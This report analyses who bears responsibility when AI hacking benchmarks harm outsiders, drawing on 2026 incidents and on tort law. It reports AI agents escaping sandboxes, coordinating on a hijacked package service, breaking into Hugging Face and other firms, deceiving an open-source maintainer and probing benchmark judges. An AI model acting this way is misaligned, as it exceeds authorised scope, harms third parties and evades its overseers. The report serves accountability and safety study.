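# Who is responsible when an AI hacking benchmark harms outsiders

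## The benchmark, the parties and the meanings of responsibility

An offensive capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well an AI model can attack systems, which in this report are mainly computer systems. The model works as an agent, meaning that a program lets it type commands, read the results and carry on for hours without a person steering. The companies that train the most capable models run such benchmarks before release, and so do public institutes and security firms, because a model that can break into a network for a tester could do the same for a criminal. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations that had no part in the testing. Responsibility for the damage could fall on whoever wrote the tasks, whoever set up the machines,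 whoever trained the model and agreed to run it with its protections off, or several of these parties.

### What ExploitGym measures

ExploitGym, a benchmark that appeared in May 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI was running it when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in that July. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure one step of an attack, turning a vulnerability into an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and on its own it may only make the program crash. An exploit is the code or input that lets an attacker use the flaw, for instance to read files that should be off limits. Getting from a vulnerability to an exploit is hard even for specialists.

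The benchmark has 898 tasks, each built on a real flaw in widely used software. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries, 185 involve V8 (the part of Chrome and similar browsers that runs JavaScript), and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The target runs in a container, a sealed package of software that behaves much like a small separate computer. It holds a freshly generated string, called the flag, which an ordinary user cannot read. To capture the flag, the model has to run code with privileges it should not have.

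To succeed, a model must capture the flag by using the flaw that the task supplied. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the full record of the attempt and decides whether the model used that flaw. Wang and colleagues wanted scores that they could compare across models and a benchmark that would help defenders find out how serious a particular flaw is, and a flag captured through a different flaw serves neither purpose. They compared two judges with human labels on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the humans on all 58 and the other on 56. Both judges voted in most of the scored runs, and a person settled their disagreements.

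With two hours and one attempt per task, and with the target's usual defences off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes, because the other 90 came by an unintended route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. With standard defences on, successes fell to 21 for GPT-5.5 and 45 for Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues read the records by hand and found that the model had usually come across a stronger flaw near the supplied one and switched to it. Less often, it had abandoned the supplied flaw as unusable and looked for another way in, sometimes by auditing the source code.

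They rightly treat this as a sign of ability. It was also public evidence, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, that a capable model with a target and a goal will often reach the goal in a way nobody specified. The evidence is limited because these were other flaws in the software under test, and exploiting them is very different from leaving the test machines.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be on tasks "where success is impossible" because nobody can exploit the flaw, and that they do not have a reference exploit for every task. Their runs, some of which lasted six hours, together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. The kernel tasks draw partly on kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries come with working exploits, so some of the remaining 659 are probably solvable, but nobody knows how many.

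A model given an impossible task can only fail or go outside the task. OpenAI evidently came to think this mattered, because after July it built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds the task's scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July run, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. It also reports success rates on ExploitGym itself of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks in May, or about 13%. The figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI had lifted the time limit, but there is little doubt that success rates rose.

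### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Developers add safeguards (filters and monitoring that block or flag misuse) to their public products. A filter left on during a benchmark spoils the measurement. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters switched back on, the filters stopped the model before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. A score of zero would have reflected the filters rather than the model's ability.

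In its later technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it wants the unfiltered figure because it has to know what a model can do to decide what safeguards the public version needs. This is a good argument, because filters can fail, and a developer that has tested only the filtered product does not know what would get through.

"Safeguards off" can mean removing the filters around a model or changing the model itself so that it refuses less. Wang and colleagues worked through two schemes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, under which the developers lift their filters for approved security research. The schemes don't undo the training that teaches a model to decline certain requests, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the tasks. For its own run in July, OpenAI described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals", which may mean that it changed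 the models as well as the filters. An outside tester cannot make such a change to a model whose inner workings the developer keeps private.

With the filters gone, preventing harm depends much more on the evaluation environment, meaning the machines, network and software the test runs on, and on whoever is monitoring it. Testers call this environment a sandbox when it is meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI also turned off the model's filters to see what it would attempt, but had a language model simulate the entire scenario. No command reached a real machine, so no outsider could be harmed. A simulation can show what a model tries to do, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the attack would have worked.

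### Author, evaluator and developer

Three parties make a test possible. The benchmark author designs the tasks and publishes or supplies them. The evaluator runs them on a model and therefore controls the machines, the network connection and the monitoring. The model developer trained the model and decides who may test it and which safeguards are turned off. Anyone outside the test who did not agree to take part is a third party, as Hugging Face was.

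One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and then ran OpenAI's models on it with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI was both author and evaluator, and OpenAI was the developer. In July 2026, different roles overlapped.

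| Test | Author | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, runs for the paper | Academic group | Academic group, with Anthropic's help on some of its own models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
| ExploitGym, internal run of July 2026 | Academic group | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Zero Energy | AISI | AISI | OpenAI |

Private firms also act as evaluators. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware that may require finding a previously unknown flaw. Astra solved 39% of the challenges in the "Hard" class and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the class above.

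The table's entry "academic group" needs a qualification, because seven of the sixteen people who signed the ExploitGym paper worked in industry: two at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and three at Google. According to a footnote, the design and the experimental method came from the academic authors, while the industry partners commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped with some of the experiments. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not decide what the tasks would be, so it was not an author in the sense that matters here. But two of its employees had signed a paper that reported the 90 off-route flags and the tasks that may have been impossible. The people who set up the July run may not have read the paper, but the company could still hardly say that it had no connection to the benchmark.

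The division of jobs also affects what each party knows. The benchmark's author is best placed to know which tasks may have no solution. The evaluator knows what its test machines can connect to, and the developer knows how the model behaved in earlier tests. When three organisations do these jobs, each may lack information held by the others that would have alarmed it. In July, a single company did two of the jobs and had the knowledge that comes with both.

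### Two kinds of harm

A benchmark can harm outsiders during a run, when the model being tested acts on a third party's machine. The break-in at Hugging Face was harm of this kind. Such harm starts from computers that the evaluator controls, and the evaluator can stop the run at any moment if it notices what is happening.

Material the author publishes can also do harm long after a test, or without any test, if a stranger downloads it and uses it in an attack. Wang and colleagues call exploit generation "dual-use" with this danger in mind, because the same skill helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first and makes attacks cheaper. They add that a skilled attacker could complete an AI agent's unfinished attempt. Running the benchmark produces such attempts, so an evaluator that posts its full records can also contribute to this second harm.

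It is hard to say how much ExploitGym's material would help an attacker. Its tasks use known flaws in particular versions of software, and they supply an input that triggers the flaw, not a finished attack. Where the team started from complete kernel exploits, it reduced each one to the minimum needed to trigger the flaw and removed the exploitation details from the description. An attacker would still have to turn that input into an attack, which is the difficult part, but leaving this out protects less as models get better at doing it.

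Precautions against one of these harms do little about the other. A sealed network protects bystanders during a run but does not stop someone from misusing a dataset they have already downloaded, and withholding exploit code does not keep a model inside its container.

### What "responsible" can mean

The claim "OpenAI was responsible" may be true in one sense of "responsible" and false in another, as may any similar claim about the benchmark's authors. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these senses in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship with everyone aboard. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints the story and explains the four senses in it.

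The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was part of his job, which is role responsibility. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship because his conduct caused it, which is causal responsibility. The captain himself blamed the winter storms, which can also be responsible in this causal sense. The courts then held him responsible, so he had to face punishment or pay damages, which is liability responsibility. The doctors thought he was responsible for his actions because he was sane enough to understand and control them, which Hart called capacity responsibility.

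Blame requires several of these together. On Johnson's account, a person is typically to blame if they had the capacity, did something they were not supposed to do, such as neglecting the duties of a role, and thereby caused harm. A driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack has caused the resulting crash but is not to blame for it. A company can also be liable without being to blame, since it may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

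For anyone whose systems a model has damaged, the most pressing consequence is the duty to repair, meaning the duty to make good the loss. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, counts it among the burdens that can follow from a wrong, alongside punishment, apology and the duty to explain oneself. Justifications and excuses have relatively little effect on the duty to repair, which is an important difference from punishment here. The duty also need not fall on the wrongdoer, since an employer can bear the consequences of what an employee did. Gardner also observes that nobody can transfer capacity or confer it on a being that lacks it, whereas the law can attach liability to a person and people can take it on by contract. Who should pay is therefore partly a matter of choice, unlike who did the damage.

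The model itself fits this scheme awkwardly. It can be a cause, as the storm can. Gardner defines capacity as the ability to account for one's actions by giving reasons. A language model will produce text of that form on request, but it is hard to say whether doing so amounts to the ability he means. Deciding who should pay compensation does not require an answer, because a model owns nothing to pay with.

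Suppose a university group writes a benchmark and a testing firm runs it. The firm hires a competent specialist to check its network, but the specialist misses a fault that no ordinary check would have found, and the model wipes a dental clinic's booking system. The firm's role was to contain the test, and its run caused the loss. But the firm did what it was supposed to do, so by Johnson's conditions it is not to blame. It may still have to compensate the clinic if the law makes whoever runs such tests liable for the damage, or if the firm agreed by contract to cover it. The university group also contributed to the loss, since the run would not have happened without its tasks. But it had no say over the network and no duty to guard it, so there seems to be little reason for it to compensate the clinic.

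## What happened in the 2026 incidents and who controlled what

Whether anyone neglected a duty in the summer of 2026 depends on what each party controlled and what it knew at the time. The published accounts show most of what each party controlled. They are less reliable about what each party knew, because nearly all of them come from the organisations whose conduct is in question. The incidents fall into three groups: OpenAI's own run of ExploitGym, tests that the security firm Irregular hosted for several developers, and a test that AISI ran with internet access deliberately left on.

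### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Warning signs began to appear in training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI meant its agents to reach the outside world only through controlled channels, including an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI later established that on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed. Within days other agents were using the service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. At about that time an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

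On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the service out late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. They rebuilt it with tighter rules and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

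By then, three groups of OpenAI staff had each seen part of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 7 July, the company knew that agents running this same benchmark had just taken over one of its internal services, but nobody had yet discovered that the rebuilt service had another flaw. The next section considers whether resuming was careless.

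The agents regained internet access on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they used exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of the company's live infrastructure. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and access keys for databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They copied users' private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account that belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark much like ExploitGym. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

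OpenAI reported in a 28 July update that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage material and another to store data, and they only read from the remaining two. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. Another provider, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", hosted one of the accounts, and OpenAI found no effect on that provider beyond the account.

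Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. It also contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found out about the intrusion at Hugging Face only because agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. An alert on 19 July led its responders to an ExploitGym run, which they stopped. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, ten days after the start of the intrusion, which Hugging Face had ended itself.

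OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, in which a model reads the agents' recorded reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company tested this afterwards, knowing what to look for, which somewhat weakens the claim. But OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents this way, and had concentrated on those rather than on research runs like this one.

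### What the outside review found

OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

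The reviewers and OpenAI differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to compute the flag, or answer, for any task, because the run used the benchmark's default value for generating flags. The agents held back because they had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper and expected it to check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked.

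OpenAI had not switched the check on. An agent could have earned full marks by handing in the flag it had computed.

The reviewers' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept looking. Which explanation is right also matters for deciding who contributed to the harm. If the agents were looking for solutions, they were tempted by benchmark material that other people had stored on Hugging Face. If they were trying to get past a judge, the temptation came from a check that was published with the benchmark. OpenAI left that check out of its own run, but the agents' instructions still warned that any other route would count as a failure.

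The review has serious limits as a basis for assigning responsibility. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had investigated the incident. Nearly all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, so they could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June, which is probably the most important question about its conduct. OpenAI also asked them to consider whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, although a yes would move some of the responsibility from OpenAI to the benchmark's developers. The reviewers concluded that it had contributed.

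OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The reviewers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had six days on the premises and more than a thousand very long records, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that Sol may have described the agents too charitably and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. The broad findings about numbers and timing are fairly secure, since the reviewers traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of motive depends more on what Sol selected for them to read.

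### Tests in Irregular's environment

On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching for similar cases in 141,006 evaluation runs in which one of its Claude models might have had internet access. By 24 July it had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments that Irregular provided, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

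Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither of them knew about the connection.

The most damaging case involved four runs by Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real domain. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it broke into the real one, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target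 was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, but it had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the attacks. The earliest attack was in April, so at least one victim may have gone about three months without knowing that it needed to change its passwords.

The July count was too low because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the records had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident among those runs. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The total is now four incidents and seven runs. So tests in Irregular's environments had been reaching the internet by mistake since January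 at the latest, and nobody at either company noticed for six months.

Anthropic's later account also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post mentions neither, and the deleted records may be the larger part of the affected company's loss. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the attacks. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Its terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave its reviewers.

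On 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model had found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and attributed it to a misconfigured test environment, since its models had also been told there was no internet access. OpenAI says the affected third parties have been notified, but does not say by whom or when.

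Meta has disclosed that one of its models breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The three developers are competitors, but EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that all of them are Irregular's clients. A mistake by one supplier could therefore affect several developers' tests at once, and a developer that checked only its own records would see only some of the effects.

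Irregular published its own findings in August. According to The Record, Irregular gave no total number of incidents and argued that the disclosed cases were not really separate because they came from a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. Irregular also said it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. Its customers are the developers who pay it, so this statement did not cover the organisations that its tests had harmed.

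Irregular gave several explanations for the shared domain name. It cited human oversight, said that the real domain was not widely known, and noted that someone can register a matching domain after a task has been written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are different causes and that Irregular did not say which one applied. The cause matters because it affects who is at fault. If the domain already existed, whoever wrote the task failed to look it up, but if somebody registered it later, the fault lies with whoever reused an old task without checking it again. Irregular seems to have done both jobs, so the cause changes its own responsibility little, but it would matter more where one organisation writes a task and another runs it. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to secure evaluations.

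### The UK AI Security Institute

In the other incidents, agents reached the internet through a flaw or a mistake, but AISI had given its agents access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

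In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. AISI says that some of the 19 actions had limited real-world effects, but it has found no resulting harm. It also acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The agents had been active since 25 July when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It was using general security monitoring because nothing had been built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties. OpenAI heard about its model's part in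 the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI also intends to have METR review the case.

AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This is more awkward because the runs started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had told the public what its models had done to Hugging Face. They also started the day after Anthropic had found that Mythos 5, running without its usual filters, had attacked a real company. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, while the AISI runs were still going. Neither Anthropic, in its July post, nor AISI, in its incident report, mentions any warning to AISI about the model it was testing.

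### What the tasks and prompts contributed

In all three groups, at least some of the agents that misbehaved had a task they could not complete in the intended way, or had reason to think so. The figures are clearest for ExploitGym, where OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI controlled the running times, but their effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, because an agent that cannot finish keeps going.

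Wijk and colleagues report a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited with the supplied flaw. Both figures may be right. Without the judge, a task counts as solved even if the agent used a different flaw, so OpenAI's models may have solved some tasks that are impossible with the supplied one.

In Irregular's environment, two of the models turned to outside systems after failing to reach the fictional target. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task, which suggests that the exercise gave it no way to quit. At AISI, errors in the prompt led some agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents with all the necessary instructions also went out of bounds in some runs, so AISI does not think the errors fully explain the behavior.

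Missing limits in the prompts also had some effect. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the model could attack, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's experience is a reason not to rely on such statements. Its prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, although it did not specify what the agents could use the internet for.

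Some later experiments tested how much the wording matters. OpenAI found that giving a model the system prompt from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. That result is preliminary, and the test also replaced the surrounding software. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the recorded attacks and changed what they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as signs of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

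This led Anthropic to revise its view of its own incidents. In July it had said they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, reasoning that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and believed it. It now says it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the history of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic describes the model as reckless and biased towards interpretations of the evidence that let it continue.

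Comparisons between models given the same task support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. At AISI, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs, though weaker models may not have got far enough to try. OpenAI found a likely source of the behaviour in its own training, which had sometimes rewarded its research model for breaking out of a task's limits. The model did so more often as training went on. A benchmark author or an outside evaluator can fix a broken task but can't change what a model learned in training.

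### Who controlled what

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI controlled nearly everything once the run had begun. The academic authors had written the tasks months earlier and had warned that some might be impossible, but they had no say over how long the agents ran or whether the judge was on. Control was less clearly divided in the Irregular case, and this was a cause of the harm. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that the network was closed, Irregular supplied an open one, and neither company checked that the prompt matched the network. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which does not admit liability.

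Developers also had more influence over outside tests than they used. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on a test's scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions. Before July, both companies could have made such terms a condition of removing the safeguards.

The table shows who had control while the tests were running.

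| Case | Tasks | Prompt | Network | Safeguards | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym run | Academic authors; OpenAI chose the settings | Task descriptions from the benchmark, system prompt from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Irregular | Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Irregular | Not stated by OpenAI | Irregular | OpenAI | Irregular, which reported the breach |
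| AISI's test of seven models | AISI | AISI | AISI, open on purpose | AISI, with the developers' permission | AISI, general security monitoring only |

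## Carelessness: what reasonable care requires and whether the model's own act excuses anyone

An organisation that could have prevented a break-in may have been careless in not doing so. Negligence is legal liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A victim who sues for it must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind that courts compensate. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) surveys US law and finds little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Any prediction about the 2026 incidents therefore relies on general principles and analogies with older cases.

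### Who owes a duty, and for which losses

Under US law, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Hugging Face therefore does not need a testing agreement with OpenAI to sue. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular can settle which of them bears a loss, but it cannot take away the rights of a company that did not sign it. English law starts from a similar duty and generally holds a public body such as AISI to the same standard as anyone else when the body's own actions cause the damage.

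An evaluator clearly owes this duty because it runs the machines the attack comes from. A developer that lifts its safeguards for an outside tester owes it too, but if someone else controls the network, the developer's duty is mainly to choose a competent tester and pass on what it knows about the model.

The benchmark author's duty is more doubtful. Courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another does, and a set of tasks harms nobody until someone runs it. But an author who knows that others will give the tasks to capable agents probably owes some care over the tasks themselves. It takes almost no effort to check that a fictional target does not share a real company's domain, or to label each task for which no working exploit exists. Proving that a flaw cannot be exploited takes much more work and would be unreasonable to demand of a university group.

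Damage may be the hardest element for victims to prove. Many courts refuse compensation for purely economic loss, money lost without any injury to the claimant's own person or property. Judges have worried that liability would have no limit, because one careless act can cost thousands of people money. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), an English case, contractors cut the cable that powered a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that batch, but nothing for the batches it could not make while the power was off. The California Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, refusing to compensate businesses that had lost trade because of a huge gas leak nearby.

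Most losses from a break-in are close to this line or beyond it. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted perhaps has the best claim, because something it owned no longer exists, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. A company that had to replace a key stored at Hugging Face has probably lost only staff time. Courts make exceptions where the two sides had a special relationship, such as that of adviser and client, but a bystander usually has no relationship with the tester, so even a plainly careless tester may owe some victims nothing.

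A negligence claim against AISI would face a more basic problem, because AISI has found no harm from its agents' 19 actions. Negligence requires damage, however careless the test was.

### What a precaution is worth

Whether a defendant breached its duty usually depends on whether it should have taken a precaution that it didn't take. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where he had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was away. Under Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the expected loss, B should be compared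 with that part. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula.

Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006 in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 0.43 such runs. If we assume, for example, that each one costs outsiders $500,000, the expected loss is about $213,000, or $21 per run. A network check that cost $50,000 and prevented nine-tenths of that loss would save outsiders about $191,000, so an evaluator that left it out would be negligent. On the same figures, nobody would be required to take a precaution that cost $300,000.

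The result is only an illustration. Four of the six runs attacked the same company because of the same shared name and open network. Runs that share a fault do not fail independently, which leaves the average unchanged but makes the failures cluster. Six bad runs from three faults therefore provide little more evidence about the underlying rate than three bad runs would. Counting Anthropic's three incidents instead of its six runs halves the expected loss. With only three incidents, a standard 95% range is about $22,000 to $311,000. The seventh run, which Anthropic found in August, was not among the original 141,006, so simply adding it to the six would be wrong.

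| Basis for the rate | Expected number in 10,000 runs | Expected loss at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 6 runs in 141,006 | 0.43 | $213,000 |
| Anthropic: 3 incidents in 141,006 | 0.21 | $106,000 |
| AISI: 10 runs in 122 | 820 | $410 million |

The conditions of the test matter even more. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. AISI gave its agents access on purpose, and its rate was about 1,900 times as high. It also tested a different mix of models and counted any out-of-scope action against a real person or organisation, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. The $410 million figure shows that a rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate in another, though it is absurd as an estimate of loss because AISI found no resulting harm.

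These uncertainties hardly matter for the simplest precautions. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine takes seconds and would have revealed the kind of open connection that Irregular's machines had. Even at the bottom of the range, the expected loss exceeds the cost of this check. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every route to the internet, and monitoring while the tests ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Unless there is a relevant fact that neither company has published, Irregular was probably negligent in not running the web page check on the network it operated, and Anthropic was probably negligent in telling its model that the network was closed without making sure.

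### What each party could foresee, and when

The probability in Hand's formula is the one a reasonable person would have estimated at the time. Courts also do not usually award damages for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. This looks like a serious obstacle with AI agents because, as Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*, neither the developer nor the user can predict the particular steps an agent will take. Yao also reports the reply that an agent's failures are foreseeable as a class even if no single failure is.

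The reply fits older law well. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. He won his case because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, whoever runs a hacking test has to foresee that the model might break into a system outside the test, but doesn't have to predict a message board or a flaw in a particular package service.

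Before May 2026, evaluators had some reason to expect harm to outsiders. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a model's capabilities prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that existing law would make the company liable. Unlike in the real incidents, the researchers asked for the worm, but the damage reaches outsiders in much the same way. AISI released tools for sandboxing agents in August 2025, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

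An evaluator that had sealed and tested its network before May could fairly call an escape a remote possibility, but one that had left the network open by mistake could not. Telling a capable program to break into a company while its machine is connected to the internet is dangerous even if the program follows its instructions, because they may lead it to the wrong company. This applies to the April run in Irregular's environment, and somewhat less strongly to the one in January, when models were weaker.

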